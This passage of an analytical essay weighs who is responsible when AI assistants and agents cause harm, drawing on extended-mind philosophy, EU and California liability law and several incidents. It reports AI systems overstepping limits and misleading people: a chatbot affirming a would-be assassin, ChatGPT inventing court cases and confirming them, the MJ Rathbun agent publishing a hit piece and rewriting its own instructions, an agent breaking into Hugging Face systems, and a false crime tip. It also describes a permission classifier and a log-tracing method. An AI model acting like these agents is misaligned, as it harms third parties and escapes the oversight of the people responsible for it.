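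According to Osler, Sarai helped Chail record and develop his plan, as a notebook might, but also seemed to be someone who shared his view of the world. People rely on each other to test what is real. Someone who hears a ringing noise may ask her partner whether he hears it too. A chatbot appears to offer the same confirmation, but it usually starts from the user's own story. In Osler's example, a user asks Claude how to recover an inheritance that her mother has hidden in a Swiss vault, and Claude accepts the story and suggests hiring a lawyer.

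Osler speculates that Sarai's agreement may have helped turn Chail's belief into action, since people with delusions often don't act on them. One case can't establish this, because Chail might have gone to Windsor without any chatbot. It is much clearer that the chatbot encouraged a plan that almost any human friend would have questioned.

A company that counts only its model's factual errors could miss this danger, because a model can tell a man it is impressed by him without making a factual error. The company would also have to test how the model responds, over weeks of conversation, to someone whose story becomes less and less plausible. A company with many users can foresee that some will be in that condition, and that they will be the least able to check what the model tells them. We can reasonably criticize an accountant for not looking up the rule, but that criticism is unfair to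 someone whose illness prevents him from doubting what he hears, so the company has to take more of the precautions in his case.

The company could reply that its model can't verify what people say about their lives, and that a chatbot that doubted everything would be useless. Osler largely accepts the first point, so she expects better fact-checking to solve only part of the problem. But a model can decline to praise a man's plan to kill someone without knowing whether he is really an assassin. Osler also doubts that companies will discourage intimate conversations, because these build the trust that brings users back. A company that learns of the danger and keeps its product too agreeable for the sake of revenue is worse than careless, because it knowingly accepts the risk.

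### Changing a model that people think with

A company can make its model less agreeable, but doing so changes something people may rely on to think. Osler borrows an example from Robert Clowes, in which Cloud-Otto keeps a list of his favourite places in an app. After some years, the free version starts showing him the ten most popular places instead, and he visits them without realising the list is no longer his.

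The developer decides when to make such a change, whether to announce it and how long to keep the old version available. It can foresee that users will keep the habits they formed with the old version, even if it can't foresee how the change will affect each of them. If an unannounced update introduced the wrong rule about vans, the accountant has a good excuse for not noticing the change, because guidance control requires that she make the new process her own and she had no chance to do so.

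Bye and Kuhlmann (2026), in *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism*, argue that institutions need a justification for restricting or altering a model that people think with, in proportion to what they disrupt. The argument has four steps:

1. A system that someone constantly relies on to work through ideas may be part of her thinking.
2. Restricting or altering it changes the conditions under which she thinks, so the change affects her as well as the product.
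3. People have a right to cognitive liberty, which includes control over their own thinking and freedom from interference with it.
4. Anyone who interferes with such a system therefore needs a stronger justification than they would need for changing an ordinary product.

Bye and Kuhlmann add that the conclusion doesn't depend on extended cognition. They hold that even if a model only supports thinking from outside, disrupting it "demands justification proportionate to what it severs".

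Bye and Kuhlmann's main example is OpenAI's retirement of GPT-4o in 2026, which affected an estimated 800,000 users and led to widespread protest. They object that critics treated the protests as proof of unhealthy dependence rather than as testimony about what people had lost. But OpenAI had described GPT-4o's answers as overly supportive, so retiring it could have protected some users from a harmful aid while depriving others of a valuable one.

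Asking for a proportionate justification helps with such cases because it doesn't forbid change. Correcting the rule about vans disrupts almost nothing and prevents fines, so the developer could justify doing it at once. Notice would still be useful, because the accountant could amend the returns she had already filed. Deleting the assistant's memory of her clients would destroy two years of work, so the developer would need a much better reason. It should also warn her and let her copy the records first. A company has a strong reason to remove dangerous flattery, but it usually has no reason to do so without warning.

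Bye and Kuhlmann propose a public register in which companies record changes to a model's memory, its handling of long conversations and its availability, along with the evidence for each change. Users could challenge a restriction and receive an explanation. The register is meant to protect users' thinking, but it would also help settle who was at fault. If it also recorded changes to the model's tax answers, the accountant could find out whether the assistant had changed shortly before it got the rule wrong.

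The argument is less convincing when the model only aids the user's reasoning and is not part of it. A newspaper can drop a columnist without justifying the decision to every reader she helps think more clearly. A user has a stronger claim against a company that encouraged them to rely on its product and holds the only copy of their records.

It is also hard to decide who should judge what a change disrupts. Bye and Kuhlmann give great weight to users' own accounts, but Chail would presumably have said that Sarai was helping him. Bye and Kuhlmann acknowledge that nobody has a settled method for telling useful support from harmful dependence, and accept that companies and regulators are sometimes right to intervene.

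### Whether users can simply leave

Companies can reply that adults chose these products and are free to stop using them. *The ethics of extension* (Stronge, 2026) describes this as the natural view if the mind ends at the skull. On this view, people choose a platform because it is convenient, and they still decide what to make of the information on their screens.

Stronge rejects that view of the mind and asks what it means to pay a monthly rent for access to part of one's own mind. He concludes that nobody should privately own technologies that perform core cognitive functions, and he recommends public funding, cooperative ownership and models that people can run on their own machines. This goes well beyond what extended cognition supports. A private company presumably made Otto's notebook, and that did him no harm. The problem with an online assistant is that the company can alter it after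 the sale, and a public agency could do the same unless something restrained it.

The reply about choice is partly right, because the accountant picked this assistant and would be more to blame if she had kept using it after she came to suspect it was unreliable. But she agreed to use it based on what she knew, so her agreement doesn't cover a weakness that the developer concealed, just as a driver doesn't accept faulty brakes by choosing a car.

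Leaving may also become harder for her each year. The assistant holds her notes on every client, and her own knowledge of tax may have faded while she relied on the assistant. In a larger firm, an employer might have chosen the assistant for her. She also can't leave over an error until she notices it, which is too late for the client with the van. Her freedom to leave is therefore a reason to expect more of her, but it does little to excuse the developer.

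### What the developer tells users

Developers also control what users know about a model's limits. A notice under every answer that the model can make mistakes doesn't help the accountant decide which answers to check. A warning that the assistant often gets vehicle deductions wrong, shown next to an answer about one, would help her much more. She has almost no excuse for an error if she ignored such a warning, but a good one if the developer knew about the weakness and didn't disclose it. A warning doesn't excuse a developer that could easily have fixed the fault.

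Companies often put their most detailed warnings in the terms of service. In *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering*, Treude (2026) examined 14 such documents for nine AI coding tools, as they stood in February 2026. Two researchers independently read the documents and classified the clauses by subject, including who owns the output and who is responsible for it.

Providers generally let users keep what the tools produce and make them responsible for it. OpenAI gives users its rights in the output and requires them to evaluate it for accuracy. GitHub requires users of its Copilot assistant to make sure that the assistant's suggestions break no law. Anthropic offers its services for use "solely at your own risk" and limits its total liability to $100 or the amount the customer has paid, whichever is greater. Some providers also require users to indemnify them, which means covering their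 losses if somebody else makes a claim. Replit, for instance, requires users to cover any loss that results from their use of its platform.

OpenAI's terms give business customers some protection against claims over the output, but customers lose it if they disabled or ignored relevant safety features, which is a sensible way to reward care.

Treude notes that products rarely display these obligations during use, so many people see them only when they open an account. If a user accepted a duty with one click two years ago, that is poor evidence that she knew about a particular danger.

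### Extension by contract

In Treude's interpretation, the documents treat an agent's behaviour as an extension of the user's intent and make users responsible for what the agent produces, however much it did without them. The companies weren't taking a position on the extended mind, but the result resembles the ownership argument, since the model's errors become the user's own.

The contractual version is much easier to satisfy than the philosophical one. Otto's notebook became part of his mind only through long and regular use, but a contract can make the accountant responsible for the first answer she receives, even in version A.

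The classical coupling conditions for an extended mind include automatic endorsement of what the resource supplies, but OpenAI's terms require users to evaluate the output. A user who trusted the model as Otto trusts his notebook, without checking it, would be neglecting her contractual duty. If she did evaluate the output faithfully, she would have a weaker claim that the model is part of her mind.

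The philosophical idea that an assistant can be part of the user's reasoning may also protect the user, because it makes tampering with the assistant a more serious wrong. None of the clauses that Treude reports gives the user this protection. In effect, the companies apply the idea where it burdens the user but don't accept the duties it would place on them.

The description also fits the accountant's intentions badly, because she wanted a lawful return and the deduction was unlawful. A developer can still ask her to bear the cost of such errors, as an insurance policy may leave the first part of a loss to the policyholder. That arrangement determines who pays, but it isn't evidence that she was careless or that the developer was careful. The client with the van also didn't sign the contract between the accountant and the developer.

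Treude considers the arrangement coherent when a person closely supervises an assistant, but doubts that it suits more autonomous agents. Treude proposes recording separately who started a task, approved the plan, carried out a change and put it into use. Such a record would also be useful for tax returns, although Treude studied only coding tools and didn't examine how courts would apply the terms.

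### Product liability in the European Union

A contract can't remove every legal duty. Under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), a person can claim compensation for certain kinds of harm from a defective product without proving that the manufacturer was negligent. The directive covers software, except for free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The Council of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* corrected this date from 9 December.

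A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Each of the developer's contributions to a user's reasoning can be relevant to whether the product is defective.

| The developer's contribution | Where it matters under the directive |
|---|---|
| The model's errors | They may make the product less safe than people are entitled to expect |
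| Its manner | Courts consider the product's presentation and design, its foreseeable use and the needs of its intended users |
| Later changes | A manufacturer can be liable for a defect that comes from an update, or from the lack of a necessary safety update, while it controls the software |
| Information about limits | Courts consider the labelling and the instructions for use |

The injured person must normally prove the defect, the damage and that one caused the other. But if she presents a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the technology still makes proof excessively difficult, the court must presume a defect or causal link that she shows is likely, though the company can try to rebut the presumption. A manufacturer can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge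 of the time.

A contractual limit on liability, such as Anthropic's $100 cap, has no effect on an injured person's claim under the directive. The injured person's own fault can reduce or cancel the company's liability, but a third party's fault can't. If a careless doctor passes on a defective model's advice and injures a patient, the developer may therefore owe the patient full compensation. This fits the view that one party's fault doesn't reduce another's.

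The client with the van, however, would probably get nothing under the directive. It covers death, personal injury (including medically recognised harm to mental health), damage to property, and loss of data, with exceptions for property and data in professional use. A fine is a purely financial loss, so the client would have to rely on other national law, such as contract or negligence. A user who suffered psychological injury from a delusion she and the chatbot built together would have a better chance, but she would still have to prove that the chatbot was defective. The developer might also argue that it had supplied bad information rather than a defective product, because the directive's preamble excludes mere information, such as the content of an e-book.

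### California's bar on blaming the AI

In California, neither the accountant nor the developer could defend a lawsuit by arguing that the AI had caused the harm autonomously. The state legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) rules out that defence for anyone who "developed, modified, or used" the AI. According to the law firm Baker Botts, the law took effect on 1 January 2026.

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) acknowledges that the committee knew of no defendant who had won with this defence. It gives a Canadian example of a failed attempt. In 2022, Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt that he could buy a full-price ticket to fly to his grandmother's funeral and claim a discount afterwards. The airline refused the discount and argued that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". A tribunal rejected the argument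 and ordered the airline to pay him $812.02.

Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, feared the bill would stop companies from presenting any evidence about how an AI system had behaved. The final text expressly allows evidence about causation, about what a defendant could foresee and about the fault of others. The accountant can therefore argue that the developer hid a known weakness, and the developer can argue that she ignored a clear warning.

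The law doesn't decide which of them should pay, and a plaintiff still has to prove the rest of the case. A responsibility gap can therefore remain. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) warns that AI systems can behave in ways neither developers nor deployers can foresee, and that courts may then struggle to apply rules based on foreseeability and blameworthiness. A developer can still argue that it could not have foreseen an error. But it would not be enough to show that it never predicted the particular answer, since companies can often foresee a kind of error without knowing when it will happen.

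Extended cognition would not help the accountant evade the law, because if she argued that the assistant was part of her own reasoning, she could hardly also claim that it had acted independently of her.

### The states' suits against OpenAI

Several American states have sued OpenAI over how its chatbot treats users and what the company told users about the risks. Florida filed the first of these suits on 1 June 2026. Its claims are product liability, negligence, and deceptive and unfair trade practices, according to Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026). In *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026), the Florida Attorney General's Office accuses the company of concealing serious risks and suppressing internal safety warnings.

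On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in its own courts under consumer protection laws. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that the states accuse OpenAI of designing ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and to simulate compassion so that people would trust it and use it more. They also allege that ChatGPT can reinforce delusions, give dangerous medical advice and encourage users to harm themselves or others, and that OpenAI failed to disclose known risks adequately. The states want damages, civil penalties and court orders requiring the company to change the product.

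OpenAI answers that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" into ChatGPT. In a statement quoted in *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), the company adds that "no system can be perfect" and points to its parental controls and break reminders. It wants to work with the states on rules for the whole industry. According to OpenAI figures reported by Levy (2026) in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, teenagers spend an average of under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT, and nearly nine in ten of those who use it do so for learning, information, skills or productivity.

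These figures suggest that most teenagers use ChatGPT in ordinary ways, but they are weak evidence about the few who may be at serious risk. Even if the average is 15 minutes, some users could spend hours a day in conversations like Chail's. The safeguards are better evidence of care, although their value depends on when OpenAI introduced them and how well they work. The states still have to prove their accusations.

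The suits closely match Osler's worry about chatbots that agree too readily, but the states don't need her theory, or any theory of the extended mind. Under consumer protection law, they can argue that OpenAI misled people about a product's safety, whether or not ChatGPT was part of anyone's thinking.

### A lawyer's invented cases

Courts have also penalised users. In *Mata v. Avianca*, an injury claim against an airline, a New York lawyer used ChatGPT for legal research and relied on cases that it had invented. In June 2023, the judge fined him, a colleague who had signed the filing, and their firm a total of $5,000. The judge saw nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool, but held that lawyers must make sure their filings are accurate. The two lawyers had made things worse by standing by the cases after the court questioned whether they existed. According to PPC Land, courts have since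 sanctioned lawyers in Florida for similar filings.

The New York lawyer tried to check one of the cases by asking ChatGPT whether it was real, and ChatGPT said it was. If ChatGPT was part of his reasoning, this was like searching his memory again to see whether he was sure. That is a poor way to test a memory and a worse way to test a model, which can repeat something it made up with the same confidence. His profession required him to look for the case somewhere else. The accountant would make the same mistake if she tested the rule about the van by asking the assistant whether it was certain.

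His colleague had less excuse, because he signed the filing without reading any of the cases. He relied on the first lawyer, who had relied on a model, and neither of them looked up the cases in a law report.

In 2023, a lawyer could plausibly claim not to know that a chatbot might invent a case. That excuse has become much weaker as such stories have spread, but knowing about the danger doesn't always prevent the mistake. Osler mentions that in 2025 a law firm representing Anthropic used Claude, Anthropic's own model, to format its citations, and Claude introduced errors that reached the court.

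The judge in *Mata* fined the lawyers for breaching their duties to the court. OpenAI was not a party to the case, so the judge did not have to decide whether it was at fault for selling a product that produced fake cases and false assurances that they were real.

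## Whether the idea holds for agents that act unwatched

Both lawyers in *Mata* could have read the filing before it reached the court. In version C, the AI agent files the tax return while the accountant sleeps, so she cannot read it first. Filing the return is an unwatched action, a step by an AI agent that its user neither sees nor approves before it takes effect.

### Where the coupling conditions fail

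Even if the accountant gives the agent every return she handles, making it a constant part of her working life, this shows only that she regularly delegates. Clark and Chalmers counted the notebook as constant because Otto rarely acts without consulting it. In the case of the van, the agent acts itself instead of giving the accountant information that she then acts on.

The condition of easy access isn't met either. The agent may keep a log that includes the rule, and the user could open it with one click, but she will do so only after the return has reached the tax office. Otto can read his entry when he has to decide which way to walk. A defender of extension could reply that Inga still believes the museum's address while she is asleep, when she can't use her memory of it. But she doesn't act on that memory in her sleep, and it is available whenever she is about to act on it.

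In version B, the accountant accepts the rule without checking it, which is careless but still counts as acceptance. In version C, she has no attitude to the rule until she reads the return, and by then accepting it can't change what the agent filed. The doubtful condition of past endorsement also fails, as it did in version B.

Treating the model's work as a process rather than a belief doesn't help here, though it did in version B. In Tetris, the player sees the rotated shape on the screen before she drops it, so she can use it in deciding what to do. The agent's overnight steps feed only into its own later steps. In Hernández-Orallo and Vold's terms, the user and the agent are a pair, A+E, rather than one extended person, A[E].

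The problem is that the agent filed the return, not that it worked at night. If it had prepared the return overnight and left it for her to approve, she could still have read it before it had any effect. One job can also include both kinds of step. If the agent stops at nine in the evening to ask whether the client also drives the van privately, and she thinks about it and answers, that exchange could be part of her reasoning even though the filing at three in the morning is not.

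### Habits and standing instructions

Defenders of extension can point out that much of what people do is also unwatched. A driver changes gear and slows for a bend while talking to a passenger. She doesn't consciously approve each movement and may not remember it, but the movements are still hers. If a process belonged to a person only when she was conscious of each step, most of what her brain does would not belong to her either.

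They can add that a person can endorse an action in advance. Someone who tells a bank to pay her rent on the first of every month has decided on each payment, even if she is asleep when the money moves. Suppose the accountant told the agent to claim every deduction the law allows and to ask her about any item over €50,000. The van cost less, so the agent didn't ask. On this view, she endorsed the agent's work when she gave it those instructions the evening before.

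The comparison with the bank is weaker than it looks. Approving a standing order amounts to approving each payment, because the order fixes the amount, date and recipient. The accountant, however, left the agent to work out which deductions the law allows. She endorsed lawful deductions, so her instruction excluded this unlawful one.

A defender could say instead that the accountant endorsed the agent's way of working, as people own their habits without approving every result. But a driver keeps some control over her habits. She can interrupt them when she notices a child in the road, and she can train herself to slow down if she keeps taking a bend too fast. The accountant is asleep while the agent works, so even if she has a button that stops it, nothing prompts her to press it. She can correct the return and rewrite her instruction in the morning, but by then the client is already exposed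 to a fine.

Being able to notice and interrupt a process can't be a general test of whether it belongs to a mind. Nobody can do either with the early stages of vision, which are surely part of seeing. But vision gives a person its results before she acts on them. The inner process most like version C is sleepwalking. Suppose the accountant walked to her desk in her sleep and filed the return. Everything that produced the filing happened in her own head, yet few people would blame her for it. If they did, it would be because she knew that she sleepwalked and had left the computer unlocked. So even if the parity principle made the agent's work part of her mind, the comparison with sleepwalking suggests that she would be excused for the filing itself and that any blame would depend on what she did the evening before.

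Standing instructions still matter for judging how she delegated. Mateescu, in *Legitimate Delegation and the Preservation of Human Agency in Trustworthy Agentic AI*, proposes five conditions for handing work to an agent without giving up one's own agency:

- The user authorises the particular activities and can withdraw her permission. Merely using a product or accepting its general terms is not enough.
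- The agent's authority has clear limits.
- She can reconstruct what it did and why.
- She can interrupt, revise or refuse what it does.
- She keeps enough skill to supervise it.

The accountant's instruction meets the condition of authorisation and, with its €50,000 limit, goes some way towards setting clear limits. A good log would let her reconstruct the night's work. But no instruction written in advance lets her refuse a filing that has already happened.

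### From approving every step to approving none

Users can keep more control than the accountant did. They can approve each step, approve work in batches (such as a whole plan or a finished return), or approve nothing. The best figures on which of these users choose come from programming.

In early 2026, new users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Experienced users did so more often. CFA UK's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, which reposts Anthropic's summary of the same research, adds that the longest stretches the agent worked without stopping had grown from under 25 minutes to over 45 in three months. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives later figures.

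| Arrangement | What the user sees before a step has effect | What users of Claude Code do |
|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step approval | Each command | They approve 97% of requests |
| Batch approval | A plan | They reject 39% of plans |
| No approval | Nothing, unless the agent stops to ask | They start 25% of interactive sessions with permission checks bypassed |

Most commands are harmless, so approving 97% of them could be sensible. An experiment with 1,053 paid testers gives better evidence that people stop reading. Partway through a coding session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in the session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more other requests. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users, but the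 decline during a session suggests that frequent requests themselves wear down attention.

Step-by-step approval therefore gives a user less control than it appears to. Someone who approves every request by reflex, like the accountant who checks nothing, has a stronger claim that the AI is part of her mind but a weaker defence if something goes wrong. The figure for plans is more encouraging, though a user may reject a plan because she wants something different rather than because she has spotted a danger.

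In August 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans. In this mode, a classifier replaces most requests for permission. It reviews each action and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the user has to approve actions again. The classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment.

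Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of the sessions in auto mode. Users had chosen their own mode, so differences in their work may explain part of the gap, and Anthropic was making the case for its own product. Still, the experiment suggests that a user who approves nothing and relies on a good automated check may be taking more care than one who approves every request without reviewing it. When the check fails, some of the fault may lie with the company that built it and made it the default.

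Such a check probably wouldn't have helped the client with the van, because it screens for dangerous actions, not mistakes about tax law. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to working systems themselves. The accountant's equivalent is to read the finished return before it goes out. She didn't need to watch the agent all night, and her main fault in version C was skipping this one easy check.

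### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

In February 2026, an agent acting on its own under the name MJ Rathbun submitted a code change to matplotlib, a software library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the library, rejected it. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, he explains that matplotlib requires a human to be involved in new contributions, and that he had written up this task so that beginners could learn from it.

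The agent then researched Shambaugh and published an attack of about 1,100 words that accused him of bias and "gatekeeping". It later published an apology, but the attack stayed online. About a quarter of the comments Shambaugh saw took the agent's side.

The agent's operator came forward anonymously some days later and called the project a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The agent ran on OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects a language model to tools, a memory and a schedule. The operator had told it to find and fix bugs, manage its own reminders, and blog often so that the operator could read the blog instead of receiving messages. When the agent reported a comment on its work, the operator usually replied, "you respond, dont ask me". After it reported the angry reaction to its post, the operator wrote, "you should act more professional".

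The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it beforehand. One line of the operator's statement, taken literally, means the operator told the agent what to say. But the line comes between two denials, so the operator probably left out a "not".

The operator also published the agent's instruction file, which Shambaugh reproduces. It describes the agent as a "scientific programming God", instructs it to have strong opinions, and includes the line "Don't stand down". Near the end, it has two prohibitions, "Don't be an asshole" and a ban on leaking private information, followed by "Everything else is fair game." The file contains none of the elaborate tricks people use to get around a model's safeguards.

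Shambaugh gives these odds for how the attack came about:

- 75% that the agent wrote and published it without the operator's instruction or approval.
- 20% that the operator ordered it, or saw it coming and approved it.
- 5% that a human wrote it, or prompted a chatbot to write it, and pretended to be an agent.

These estimates come from one person, the target of the attack, who made them without the operator's logs. He does set out the evidence against his own view, including that the operator is anonymous and could have invented the file. One of his better clues is that the account was active for 59 hours without a break. In an interview for the Casualty Actuarial Society's *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution*, he says nobody could have steered the agent that whole time, but accepts that somebody could have steered it during the attack, which took only an hour or two.

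If a human wrote or ordered the attack, we can blame that person without any theory of the mind, just as we would blame someone who hired a writer to do it. The idea that the agent was part of the operator's reasoning matters only if the agent acted alone, and in that case it fails, because the operator hadn't read the accusations and, on this account, had no opinion of Shambaugh. Treating "respond how you want", another of the operator's replies, as an endorsement of whatever followed would mean that the operator believed a set of claims about a stranger in advance. It is more accurate to say that the operator gave up a chance to notice trouble. When the agent reported a comment and waited for guidance, the operator could have decided its next step but declined to think about it.

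### Three parties behind one agent

If Shambaugh's most likely explanation is correct, the operator's first possible fault was to set up the agent in this way. The agent blogged often, answered its critics and published without review, so the operator could have foreseen that it might publish something unfair about somebody. Shambaugh knew of no earlier attack of this kind, so the operator might plead that nobody could have predicted it, but the more general risk was still foreseeable.

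The agent could also edit its own instructions, and the operator didn't know when "Don't stand down" and a line about championing free speech were added. If the agent added those lines, the operator is less to blame for the wording but still has to explain why nobody was reading the file.

The operator's conduct in the six days after the attack is a stronger basis for blame. The agent had reported the reaction, so the operator could no longer claim not to know about it. Stopping the agent and removing the post would have taken little effort, but the operator kept the agent running throughout. Even if a human wrote the attack, that person left it online. The eventual apology was conditional. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* quotes it as beginning "If this 'experiment' personally harmed you".

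The models' developers are harder to assess because the public doesn't know which model wrote the attack. The operator switched between models from several companies so that no company could see everything the agent was doing. The operator is therefore to blame for making it harder for developers to notice a pattern. But even without seeing a pattern, a developer can train its model not to write a long attack on a named volunteer. According to Shambaugh, ChatGPT and Claude refuse such requests on their own websites. If so, one developer may have failed to make its model behave as well when it worked as an agent. The other companies' models may have supplied only bug fixes, but those companies remain under the same suspicion.

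OpenClaw's makers chose how much the agent could do by itself. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes the design. OpenClaw adds the instruction files to the model's input on every turn, and the agent can change them. By default, it also prompts the agent every 30 minutes to check whether anything needs attention. The default instruction file includes the line "This file is yours to evolve." OpenClaw's makers could foresee that some agents' instructions would drift. They could have required the owner to approve each change, which would have protected people like Shambaugh and shown who wrote "Don't stand down".

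Shapira and colleagues also found evidence in the makers' favour. During two weeks in a laboratory, their six OpenClaw agents very rarely used these features to act on their own initiative. They usually asked for detailed instructions, even when their owners had told them to be autonomous. Faults in the scheduling may explain some of this, but the finding suggests that MJ Rathbun's independence came largely from its operator, who told it to manage its own schedule and stop asking questions.

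Sometimes no outside user is involved. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that in July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved killing in Philadelphia. The model's task was to invent and perform example tasks on random webpages.

### Tracing the harm to the decision to deploy

If an agent's unwatched actions are not part of its user's thinking, blaming her for them requires another reason. The most natural candidate is tracing, which holds her responsible for them because of an earlier choice that she did control. The accountant had no control at three in the morning, but the evening before, she chose to let an agent file a return that nobody would read. She knew that models get tax rules wrong, so she could foresee a harm like a false deduction.

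Tracing also explains why the operator's short replies matter. People often make the decision to deploy an agent more than once. The accountant makes it again every evening, and the operator made it again with every "dont ask me". Each time, they had another chance to reconsider, with more evidence about how the agent behaved.

The method has limits. Suppose the accountant's agent couldn't log in to the tax office's website, so it filed with a colleague's password that it found on the computer. If she had no reason to expect anything like that, we can learn little from her decision to delegate about whether she is to blame for the break-in. An agent that rewrites its instructions raises a similar problem, because the agent that does the harm may be very different from the one she chose to run. We can trace the harm to her decision to let it rewrite them, but only if she knew it could.

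Tracing also neglects the content of what someone says, a weakness Rainey saw in the case of neural implants. The operator may have been reckless about Shambaugh's reputation without any malice towards him. Someone who wrote the same accusations by hand, knowing they were false, would have done something worse. Extension would have erased that difference by making the accusations the operator's own.

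### Principals, employers and animal keepers

Under the long-established law of principal and agent, an agent's acts bind the principal if they fall within the authority that the principal gave, or led others to believe she had given. The accountant is her client's agent in this sense, which helps to explain why the tax office treats the return as his. The same reasoning makes the AI agent's filing count as the accountant's, without any claim about her mind, because she gave it the job and the means to file.

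The comparison fails when the AI agent exceeds its authority. A human agent who does so has usually broken a duty, and the principal or the injured person may be able to sue him. A client whose accountant embezzles his money can seek compensation from her, but she can't seek it from her AI agent, which owes her no loyalty and owns nothing. MJ Rathbun's operator could likewise say that the attack was unauthorised because it broke the rule against being an asshole. If the agent were human, that defence would shift attention to someone who could answer for the attack, but here there is no such person. Mateescu writes that delegation in organisations redistributes responsibility without suppressing it, which holds only if whoever receives the task can bear some of the responsibility.

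Employers' liability closes part of this gap. An employer generally has to pay for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, however carefully she chose and supervised them. This is reasonably fair, because she gains from the work and can insure against the losses. The same rule for AI agents would make the operator pay Shambaugh for any damage the law recognises, whatever the operator had foreseen. The operator had told the agent to blog about its work, so the attack was arguably part of the job. But an employer normally pays because the employee did something wrong. If a model can't do wrong in the legal sense, a court would have to pretend that it can, or ask whether a human who acted the same way would have done wrong.

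The rules for animals avoid that problem, because nobody has to show that a dog behaved wrongfully. Traditionally, in English and American law, the keeper of a wild animal is liable for the harm it does even if she was careful. A careful keeper of a tame animal is liable only if she knew that this animal was dangerous. If an agent is like a tame animal, a careful operator might escape liability for the first attack but not for a second. If it is like a wild one, she would be liable from the start. After enough incidents like Shambaugh's, it becomes harder to argue that an unsupervised agent that can publish is tame.

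Unlike a dog, an AI agent has a developer, who can replace its model overnight and sell thousands of identical copies. A rule that held only the keeper liable would let the developer avoid paying for defects that the keeper couldn't discover. Both kinds of no-fault liability also determine who pays, not who deserves blame. They would treat the operator who ignored the agent for six days the same as one who stopped it within a minute, except perhaps in the size of the damages.

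### Whether each link answers for its own choices

Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, proposes assigning responsibility by following the chain of decisions. He starts from promise theory, an approach to systems whose parts make their own decisions. Its basic rule is that no part can make a promise on behalf of another. He uses this rule to derive the "Downstream Principle", under which whoever receives something decides whether to accept it and is responsible for that decision.

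In the accountant's case, the steps would run as follows:

1. The agent program sends the client's details to a language model, which is responsible for accepting the request and responding to it.
2. The model returns the wrong rule. The program is responsible for accepting the answer and acting on it, since it could have rejected it.
3. The program asks the tax software to file the return. The tax software is responsible for allowing that.
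4. The accountant, as the agent's owner, keeps "the ultimate responsibility" for it.

This helps find where someone could have put a check. The agent program could have compared the rule with the tax code, and the tax software could have required a human signature. The makers of each part may be at fault for leaving out these checks.

Burgess, however, mostly uses "responsible" in a causal sense. The agent program passed on the wrong rule, but it can't deserve criticism for that. If each autonomous part answers for its own choices, Burgess needs a further reason to hold the owner responsible for all of them. He observes that a human clone would not be the original person's responsibility, which suggests that a sufficiently independent agent wouldn't be its owner's either. He avoids that result for now by treating programmed agents as stand-ins for human intentions, but he expects that society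 may one day treat them first as minors and later as responsible individuals.

The Downstream Principle can also direct attention to the wrong party. The tax office is downstream of everyone else and accepted the return, yet it isn't responsible for the false deduction. Readers who believed the attack on Shambaugh could have been more sceptical, but that doesn't clear whoever released the agent. Burgess allows that negligence may shift the balance of blame, but then blame depends mostly on the ordinary questions of what each person controlled and could have foreseen.

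### Records that link an action to a person

None of these approaches can divide responsibility if nobody knows who operated the agent. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1373* identifies neither MJ Rathbun's operator nor the underlying model. Shambaugh learned about the operator's short replies only because the operator volunteered an account of them, which he can't check.

*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) explains why such cases are hard to trace. The victim sees what the agent does but not which company's model it uses. The company that hosts the model has logs linked to customers' accounts, but it can't tell which session caused the harm. When an OpenAI agent broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in 2026, Hugging Face detected and contained the attack, while OpenAI separately noticed something odd in one of its tests. The companies identified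 the source only when the two investigations connected.

Chocron and colleagues propose using a marker to connect the two halves of the evidence. An authorised body, such as the police or a platform's abuse team, places an unusual string of characters where the agent will read it, then asks the model companies to search their logs for that string within a short period. A match identifies the account. In their tests, this worked almost perfectly when the operator wasn't trying to hide. If the operator paraphrases everything before the model sees it, the marker is instead a distinctive combination of subject and style, which the agent can't lose without doing its task worse.

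MJ Rathbun read comments on its code, so somebody could have put such a marker in one. The logs might also have shown whether the operator ordered the attack, which would be better evidence than Shambaugh's odds. But the method works only if the agent is still reading and the model company cooperates, and it doesn't cover operators who run a model on their own machines. The method can also expose the person behind an account, so Chocron and colleagues would limit it to authorised requests and keep a record of each one.

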